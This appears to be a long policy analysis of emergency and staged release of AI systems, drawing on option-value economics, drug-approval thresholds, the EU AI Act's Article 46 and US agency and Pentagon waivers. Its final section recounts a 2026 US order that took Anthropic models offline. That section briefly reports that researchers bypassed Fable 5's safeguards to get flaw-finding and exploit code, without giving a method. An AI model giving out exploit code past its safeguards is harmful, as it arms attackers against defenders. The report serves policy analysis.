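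Fisher points out that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so even a decision-maker who cares only about averages should count the option value. That value is never negative, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it does not always outweigh the losses from delay. For example, if the hospital model had only a 1% chance of being bad, releasing it irrevocably would be worth about 223 days and waiting about 208.

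The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Delaying a release has no option value if nobody runs the missing tests during the delay, or if the developer will release the model whatever the tests show.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Botanists can research the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest, but a company has to drill an offshore oil field to find out how much oil it holds. When only development provides the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. Charlier makes the same point about genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. If only an irreversible release can show what they do, the reason to hold back may disappear.

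*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for waiting also fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This could be true in some emergencies, such as when a patient needs surgery this month and would gain nothing from a safer hospital network next year.

### Standards of proof that depend on the disease

In a conventional drug trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether it is meant for a mild condition or a fatal one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead chose the threshold that minimises the expected harm from approving a useless drug or rejecting one that works. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to weigh the two errors.

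Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the drugs that reach a trial work. The trial gives each drug a score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for useless drugs and 2.8 for working ones. The regulator should approve a drug when its score implies that rejecting it would do more expected harm than approving it. If wrongly approving a drug does five times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, a regulator using the best pass mark approves 2.4% of useless drugs, close to the conventional figure, and rejects 20% of working ones. If the two errors do equal harm, it approves 8% of useless drugs and rejects 8% of working ones. If wrongly rejecting a drug does five times as much harm, it approves 20% of useless drugs and rejects only 2.4% of working ones.

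For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, an earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put the best false-approval rate at 27.9%, more than eleven times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was below 2.5%, so by this method the standard was too lenient. The same reasoning supports the FDA's decision to hold COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people to a stricter standard than drugs for patients in intensive care.

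Regulators have been slow to choose thresholds in this way. The FDA has published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier evidence with new results to estimate the probability that a drug works. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, notes that the first approach the FDA proposes for setting the standard of success is still to control the false-approval rate.

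The method could suit a medical AI system with a single use, since the burden of the disease is known and a trial can measure the benefit. It would not work for a frontier model, because disease-burden tables don't include the harm from a leaked hacking tool and a trial can't sample the people who would misuse it. The calculation also relies on knowing roughly how much harm a wrongly approved drug would do, which is more reasonable for a drug that turns out to be useless than for an AI model that turns out to be dangerous.

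### Economic models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to AI across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems.

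In one numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it also makes a disaster worse. When damages are small compared with output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

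These decades-long timescales do not apply to an emergency. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. If it were twice as productive from the beginning and improved by 2.6% a year, about a quarter of sectors would switch at once under the same condition for adoption. An emergency request concerns a product that is supposed to be much better than the alternative right away. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

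"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, argues that a company that bears only part of the damage from a new technology will adopt it too early, and that the sectors that adopt first may be those where the public has most to lose. A tax on use that differs by sector could correct both problems, but regulators may not know enough to set it. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leaves the other sectors free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this ban is better than no regulation, and they see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating AI systems by use. An emergency exception removes part of such a ban in the sectors where mistakes do the most harm.

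Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. He assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that the chance of noticing it is proportional to the scale of use. Applied to the hospital example, this means there is no test. The developer releases the model to a share *x* of users for three months and then to everyone, unless it has noticed harm. If a release can't be undone, the expected number of days prevented is

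63 + 135x − 126x²

The first term is the value of waiting three months and learning nothing. The second combines the benefit of early use with the chance of noticing a bad model before everyone has it. The third is the lasting harm from copies already in use when someone notices the problem. The best choice is to release to about 54% of users first, which is worth 99 days, compared with 72 for releasing to everyone at once. If a release can be undone, the third term disappears and the developer should release to everyone immediately, which is worth 198 days.

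Without a test, even someone who thinks a model is probably bad may have reason to release it. If withdrawal works perfectly, releasing the hospital model for three months to find out whether it is bad is better than never releasing it, as long as the chance that it is bad is below 57%. Gans calls learning from laboratory tests instead of from use "lab learning". When laboratory tests can show whether a model is bad, the chance to learn is no reason to release it faster, and it can be a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible.

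The case for early release depends on whether the harm can be assessed beforehand. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But testers can look for hacking ability before release, as the UK AI Security Institute did. Gans's argument therefore supports early release more strongly for a tutoring system than for a hacking tool. It also relies on somebody noticing the harm before it becomes irreparable, which the slow tracing of the Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt.

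### Limits on scale and speed

A developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy that does best in the worst case when the regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would at the same level of confidence, for instance because it bears only part of the harm.

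One proposed policy resembles a regulatory sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then may proceed freely until it reaches a hard quota and must stop. Below the quota, the policy does not distort the developer's decision to stop if it finds a problem. The quota guards against a problem called weak optimism. If disasters are rare and severe, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident, and it keeps going even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A tax that rises steadily with scale does not prevent this and can lead to arbitrarily bad results. The regulator may raise the quota as it learns more, but only based on its own confidence, not the developer's.

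For the hospital model, the quota could be 40 teams. The developer could not expand to 400 just because the first month passed without incident; the regulator would need evidence that convinced it independently. The quota protects people only if it is small enough that a disaster within it would be tolerable. If one leaked copy could cause the worst outcome, a limit of 40 teams does little to guarantee safety.

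In a related proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let the regulator release a system immediately or start with a sandbox. If the regulator uses the sandbox, it then decides from the results whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm does not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

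Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. The best worst-case policy in that case is a cap on how much the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the developer goes more slowly because of something it has privately learned, the regulator does at least as well as on its own path. The paper also shows that this is the only policy with the same guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep to later. This matters in an emergency, when companies and ministers may press a regulator to abandon the cap.

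A speed limit is a formal version of staged release, since access widens in steps and each step depends on what the last one revealed. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that scale can never be reduced, which is truer of open weights or published knowledge than of a hosted service. A regulator could let a hosted service grow faster as long as it could order a reduction. They also assume that the regulator can calculate its own path from a reasonable estimate of the danger. Without that estimate, it can still impose a cap, but may set it too high or too low.

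### Whether the extra time makes the model safer

In the worked example, waiting reveals whether the model is bad but does not improve it. In practice, developers may use the time to fix problems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how valuable this is when nobody knows how productive safety research is. It studies the development of frontier models rather than their release. In the paper, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will not exceed a ceiling and that each advance in capability will arrive by a deadline. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, whose choices the paper does not analyse.

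By the end of his scenario, safety research must have cut the risk by a factor of about 57 to meet the ceiling. If research is as productive as he assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months with all of the developer's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. The regulator can therefore keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30).

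One of his policies first devotes all computing power to safety research, then follows the normal course of development. At the lowest research productivity for which both promises hold under this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% when development runs at full speed and research is as productive as he assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two, so for people in an emergency that lasts less than two years, the delay is the same as never having the model.

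The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The other inputs also rest on judgement, so none of these figures is a forecast. The relationship between them is more informative than their values, and it implies that a short delay gives little protection if safety research is unproductive. Gan also separates the danger of creating a more capable model from that of continuing to run the current one, and a pause in development removes only the first. A regulator that delays a release should therefore know what the developer will do with the time.

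### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason to wait until more is known. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a version limited to irreversible harm, which he treats as giving up some benefit now to keep options open while new information arrives. In the hospital example with irrevocable release, waiting gives up the 9 days of net benefit from using the model during the test, and it keeps open an option worth 126 days. With s at 5%, that option would be worth only 6.3 days, and a regulator that waited would lose more benefit than it gained.

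Critics object that the precautionary principle covers the risks of acting but not those of failing to act. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Business and Finance, Gans described the signatories as following the precautionary principle. His own analysis implies that a pause has a hidden drawback when harms appear only in use, because society is no better informed at the end of it.

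Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If ransomware shuts an emergency department that the model would have protected, patients may die. A rule against irreversible harm would then forbid both releasing and waiting, so the principle can only serve as a reason to prefer the option that leaves more room for correction, which is often a limited release. The principle is most persuasive when the worst result of releasing the system is much more harmful than the worst result of waiting, as may be true for a frontier model but usually isn't for a program that schedules operations.

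### People who did not consent

The worked example subtracts one group's losses from another group's gains. Most of the gains go to hospitals that chose to use the model and to their patients, while the losses may fall on outsiders. Economists call such a loss an externality and usually propose making the developer pay for it. Having to pay gives the developer a reason to be careful, but the victims still did not choose to be exposed to the risk.

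Many people think it is worse to harm a stranger than to fail to provide a benefit of the same size. Multiplying the harm in the formula by a weight *w* accounts for this view. With perfect withdrawal, releasing the hospital model to everyone has an expected benefit of 9 days a month and an expected harm of 6, so it beats waiting only if *w* is below 1.5. The limited release beats waiting only if *w* is below 7.5. Someone who gives harm to outsiders twice the weight of benefit to users would therefore reject the full release and accept the limited one.

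Others reject any weighting and hold that nobody may expose people to serious risk without their consent, whatever the benefit to others. Taken strictly, this would rule out most public decisions, including many decisions to wait, because patients who lose protection during a delay haven't consented to that either. A more workable version requires that the people at risk have some say through an authority that answers to them, know about the release and receive compensation if it harms them. An emergency authorisation by a public regulator can meet these conditions. A developer that releases its own model early cannot meet the first condition, even if its estimate of the benefits is correct.

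### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a bad hospital model usually does nothing, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 180,000 days of closure during the three months of testing, equivalent to closing about 500 hospitals for a year. The average harm from a bad model is still 180 days, so early release with perfect withdrawal still comes out 9 days ahead on average. But it now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a national disaster.

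The average is a poor guide to this gamble because closing 500 hospitals at once does more damage than closing them at different times, when neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. A count of days closed does not capture this difference. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume a planner who cares only about averages, and they acknowledge that the degree of risk aversion and the form of the damage strongly affect the balance between growth and disaster.

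The probability of the disaster is also very uncertain. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100. In the example, early release would be 153 days worse than waiting if the true chance were ten times higher than assumed, and 25 days better if it were ten times lower. Those two chances also differ by a factor of 100, so reasonable experts could disagree about whether to release early.

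A regulator could respond by setting a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe and comparing average benefits and harms only for releases that stay below it. Then no amount of ordinary benefit could justify exceeding the ceiling. Assessors would still have to estimate the probability, but only well enough to judge whether it was above or below the ceiling. The period the ceiling covers matters a great deal because risk accumulates. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for two years would run a total risk of about 21%.

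## Emergency exceptions in laws on AI

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act contains an emergency exception for high-risk AI systems. Officials who apply it assess whether there are exceptional reasons for haste and whether the system already meets the Act's requirements. They do not calculate whether early release would do more good than harm. American rules are looser. A federal agency can waive safeguards on the AI it uses itself, and the Pentagon can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons.

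### How Article 46 works

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, may allow a specific high-risk AI system onto the market or into use before its conformity assessment is complete, according to the wording in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The authority can do this only on a "duly justified request". The article does not restrict who may make the request, so it could come from the provider or from a public body that wants to use the system.

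The EU exemption requires exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. These grounds are wider than those for an American emergency use authorisation (EUA), and no minister has to declare an emergency first. A wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals could count as a threat to life and health, though it could not justify an EUA. The flaw-finding model for hospitals would still not qualify, because it is probably not a high-risk system in EU law and so has no conformity assessment to postpone. The same is true of frontier models in general, whose release in the United States falls under separate arrangements in Executive Order 14409.

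The permission is valid only in the country that grants it, and only for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment "without undue delay". Article 46 sets no maximum length, so an authority could grant three weeks or a year.

The authority must then inform the European Commission and the other member states, though it may leave out sensitive operational data about police work. They have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation counts as justified. If another state objects, or if the Commission thinks that the authorisation breaks EU law or that the system does not meet the requirements, the Commission consults the country concerned and hears the companies involved. If it then decides that the authorisation is not justified, the national authority must withdraw it.

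This lets outsiders veto a permission, but only slowly. The Commission must open consultations without delay, yet it has no deadline for deciding, and an objection does not suspend the permission in the meantime.

### Police and civil protection

Law-enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using a system before applying for authorisation in an urgent situation for exceptional reasons of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. A threat to the environment or to a factory is not enough by itself. They must apply during or after the use, without undue delay.

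The Act sets a more exact deadline for live facial recognition in public places. Police who start using it in an emergency without permission must apply for permission within 24 hours. For other high-risk systems, "undue delay" could mean a day or several weeks, depending on who interprets it.

If the market surveillance authority refuses permission, the police or rescue service must stop using the system at once and discard all results and outputs. This rule removes much of the incentive to use a system that would never have gained permission. Police could not, for example, keep a list of suspects the system produced. But if they have already arrested someone on the list, discarding it does not undo the arrest and may destroy the evidence that the person needs to challenge the arrest.

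### The requirements stay in force

Article 46 waives the assessment procedure, but the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's substantive requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The FDA can authorise a drug that "may be effective", but Article 46 has no such lower standard.

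For most listed uses, this makes the emergency route stricter in one respect than the ordinary one. A provider of hiring or dispatch software normally checks its own compliance, but the emergency route would require it to convince an authority and might save little time.

The exception is more useful for biometric systems, because their providers may need an outside notified body, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Providers cannot shorten a notified body's queue. However, for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum services will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the same office would make both the emergency decision and the ordinary one.

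The requirements leave room for judgement. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the risk that remains after safeguards must be "acceptable". During a disaster, an authority could decide that a risk it would normally reject is acceptable. A generous reading of these words could allow much of the weighing of benefit against risk that Article 46 seems to exclude.

### A flood in 2028

Suppose a river floods on 1 March 2028. A company has software that listens to emergency calls and ranks addresses in the order rescue boats should reach them. Ranking emergency calls and dispatching rescuers are listed uses, so the software is high-risk. A program that only forecast river levels would probably not be high-risk and would need no exception. The company has not finished its internal assessment, but people are stranded on roofs, so the civil protection agency starts using the software that day and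 applies for authorisation on 3 March.

The authority reviews the company's tests, in which the software recognises 95% of life-threatening calls in the region's main language but only 70% in a minority language, because the training data contained few such calls. Overwhelmed dispatchers recognise 80% in either language. Of every 1,000 life-threatening calls, 900 are in the main language and 100 are in the minority language.

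| Who ranks the calls | Main language | Minority language | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Software for all calls | 855 | 70 | 925 |
| Software for the main language, dispatchers for the other | 855 | 80 | 935 |

An official who compared only totals could approve the software for all calls, since it recognises 125 more than the dispatchers do. Under Article 46, the authority must first decide whether the data adequately represent the people who will call. If it concludes that they do not, it must refuse, and the region goes back to the 800 calls that dispatchers recognise. The company can avoid a refusal by applying to use the software only for calls in the main language. That version is more likely to meet the requirements, and it also recognises the most calls. Applying the standard improves the result here because the fault affects one group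 of calls that dispatchers can handle. If the software were slightly too inaccurate for everyone, a refusal would only lead to more deaths.

The authority approves the narrower use on 8 March for six weeks and informs the Commission and the other states the same day. They can object until 23 March, but the flood is over by 15 March, so their review comes too late to protect anyone from it. The review can still stop the agency from using an emergency permission for ordinary calls in April.

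If the authority had instead refused on 8 March, the agency would have had to discard the rankings while boats were still out. Article 46 makes no exception for outputs that rescuers still need. Dispatchers could still draw up a new list by hand from the call recordings, because the calls are inputs. An agency that expects a refusal should have a manual list ready before it applies for authorisation.

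### AI in regulated products

Article 46 does not apply to AI in a product such as a medical device, which is covered only by the exceptions in that product's own law. For medical devices, Article 59 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation lets a national authority permit a device that has not gone through the normal procedures if using it is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. In exceptional cases the Commission can extend the permission to the whole EU, which it cannot do under Article 46.

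The medical exception does not expressly require the authority to find that the device meets every substantive requirement. On paper, a hospital could therefore get an unfinished AI system for reading scans more easily than a rescue service could get one for ranking calls. Software that sorts emergency patients may be both a medical device and a listed use. The July 2026 amendment clarifies that this software follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, so the medical exception would presumably apply too.

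Emergency exceptions for some other products have a different trigger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added emergency conformity-assessment procedures to the laws on machinery, protective equipment, gas appliances and several other products. These procedures are for an "internal market emergency", a disruption at the level of the EU market, so a flood in one region would probably not trigger them.

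### The position after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the rules around Article 46 but apparently not the article itself, since none of the amendment's 47 recitals mentions it. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the substantive requirements and the duties of providers. Article 46 is in the fifth section, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Nobody can have needed it yet, because no provider has to complete a conformity assessment under the Act before December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products.

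Some providers may not need an emergency exception even after the duties begin. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment. A rescue service that bought its software in 2027 could keep using it during a flood in 2028. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, however, and AI systems tend to change often.

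The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products regulated mostly by their own laws rather than by the Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, and Article 46 will not be part of them.

It is also less clear who decides, because the Commission's AI Office is now the sole market surveillance authority for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. If the maker of a frontier model built the flood software itself, the request might have to go to the AI Office, although Article 46 was written for decisions made by a national authority and reviewed by the Commission. The Commission would then be reviewing its own office's decision. The recitals keep national authorities in charge where a sector has its own supervision, but they do not explain how an emergency request would work.

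The amendment's stated reason for postponing the duties is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Both matter even more in an emergency, because an authority that has to judge a system's accuracy within days needs trained staff and a standard to measure it against.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

The American rules for civilian agencies come from a memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) covers only the AI that federal agencies use themselves. It does not apply to private companies, national security systems or a county's emergency services.

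The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight, offer a way to appeal and take feedback from users. They had until April 2026 to document that they do all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

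An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, even without an emergency. The officer must conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede the agency's critical work. In a flood, a federal disaster agency whose tests would take six weeks could waive the testing and keep the human oversight and monitoring. Article 46 leaves every substantive requirement in place, while the American officer can waive the one that causes the delay, even if it is the most important.

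The officer must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver and give the evidence behind the decision. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, as far as the law allows, or state that it has no active waivers. A waiver has no expiry date, but the officer can revoke it at any time and must certify every year that it is still valid.

Under the memorandum, the Chief AI Officer grants waivers but is also expected to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which is a weakness because the same person is responsible for getting more AI into use. OMB receives a report on waivers but does not have to approve them. Publication is the main check, and it works only if journalists, legislators or affected people read the summaries.

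### The Pentagon's waiver

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, along with some less autonomous ones. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), covered weapons need a senior review in addition to the standard weapons review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence must approve a system before formal development and again before the military fields it, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

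It is unclear how often this has happened. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Urgent need is most likely to arise in wartime, when developers have had the least time to test a weapon and soldiers will use it most. In the waiver's favour, delay can also lead to soldiers' deaths, and one identifiable senior official has to make the decision. But outsiders cannot judge how that official has used the power if nobody publishes the waivers.

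The waiver's importance depends on which weapons need the review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a system outside the definition needs no waiver. More systems may soon come close to meeting that definition. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future AI systems that start actions while humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The comparison below uses the waiver's terms from the 2023 directive,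 which a revision could change.

| | EU AI Act, Article 46 | US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Pentagon, directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment or key assets | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
| Decision-maker | National market surveillance authority; the Commission can overrule it | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
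| Minimum evidence | The system meets the substantive requirements | Written risk assessment of the particular system | None set for the waiver; the standard weapons review remains |
| Time limit | Limited period while the assessment is completed; no fixed maximum | None, but yearly certification | None stated |
| Publicity | Notice to the Commission and other states | Report to OMB and public summary | No public notice required by the directive |
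| Withdrawal | By the national authority, which must act if the Commission decides against | By the Chief AI Officer at any time | No set procedure |

Only Article 46 lets an outside body overturn the decision, and only the OMB memorandum requires that the public be told about it. None of the three requires anyone to tell the people affected that a system is in use under an exception. By contrast, recipients of an EUA product must get a fact sheet and can refuse the product. Someone calling for a rescue boat could hardly refuse the software, but the agency could tell callers afterwards how their calls were ranked, unless it had been required to discard the rankings.

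### Temporary use without an emergency

A provider can often gather evidence from real conditions without claiming an emergency, for example through an EU regulatory sandbox. The supervising authority's final report on the sandbox can then speed up the conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

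Article 60 of the Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, and the test may last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 60 originally covered only listed uses. The amendment extended it to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, and allowed member states to set up similar schemes for other products, such as vehicles.

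These conditions rule out most tests in the middle of a disaster. The flood software could not rank real calls under Article 60, because nobody can ask a stranded caller for informed consent or reverse a decision to send the boat elsewhere. But the company could have used a sandbox in a dry year to replay recorded calls from earlier floods. It would then have found the problem with the minority language before the software handled real emergencies, and the authority would have had a report to work from in March 2028.

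The OMB memorandum has a looser equivalent, which exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of users or months, so a careless agency could label a large deployment a pilot.

The Pentagon has gone further with counter-drone weapons. The policy is not specifically about AI, though some of these weapons may use it. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum directing officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and any refusal needs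 a signed explanation. These explanations create a record of refusals, which officials elsewhere rarely have to provide. The requirement also makes approval easier than refusal for a cautious official, unless approvals need a signed explanation too.

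## Government-cleared releases of frontier models in the United States

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless forced two frontier models offline, let approved users resume using one of them, and approved the first users of a third. It relied on export controls and requests because Congress had given it no power over AI releases comparable to the FDA's over medicines.

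### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. This provisional release was much like the one in the hospital example, and no law required Anthropic to get permission first.

President Trump gave the government a formal role on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

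1. ask the government whether its model is covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners; and
3. choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. A developer that followed the framework would release its model first to the government, then to selected defenders, and later to everyone else. The order sets no minimum interval between the last two releases. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so hospitals like those in the earlier example could be among the early users.

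The order says that its section on releases does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither a hospital left off the list of partners nor a developer whose review ran late could use the order to sue.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and if agencies collect sensitive details of many models in one place, that collection becomes a target for attackers.

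### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably check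 its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including the American defenders who were using Mythos 5.

A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. They had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, as Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had mentioned only that the model found minor flaws that were already known.

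Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, removing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The government also had reason to worry about a small breach. Only safeguards prevented the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and a method that defeats them in a minor case could be a step towards defeating them in a serious one. Anthropic replies that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

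Accounts conflict about the days before the letter. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, writes that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before launch and that Anthropic had to disable it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint (CEPA). But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says only that the government helped test the safeguards. "Cleared" is therefore probably too strong. Without a clearance procedure, a company could take the end of testing as consent while officials considered the matter open.

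### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has used such notices fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*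 (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that Lutnick named this risk.

Lawyers disagreed about how well these grounds fitted. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether a company exports anything when foreigners use a model it hosts. It also described as odd the letter's reliance on a rule about military intelligence, even though the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world.

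Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks which technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other available models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would end the restriction. It also asks whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

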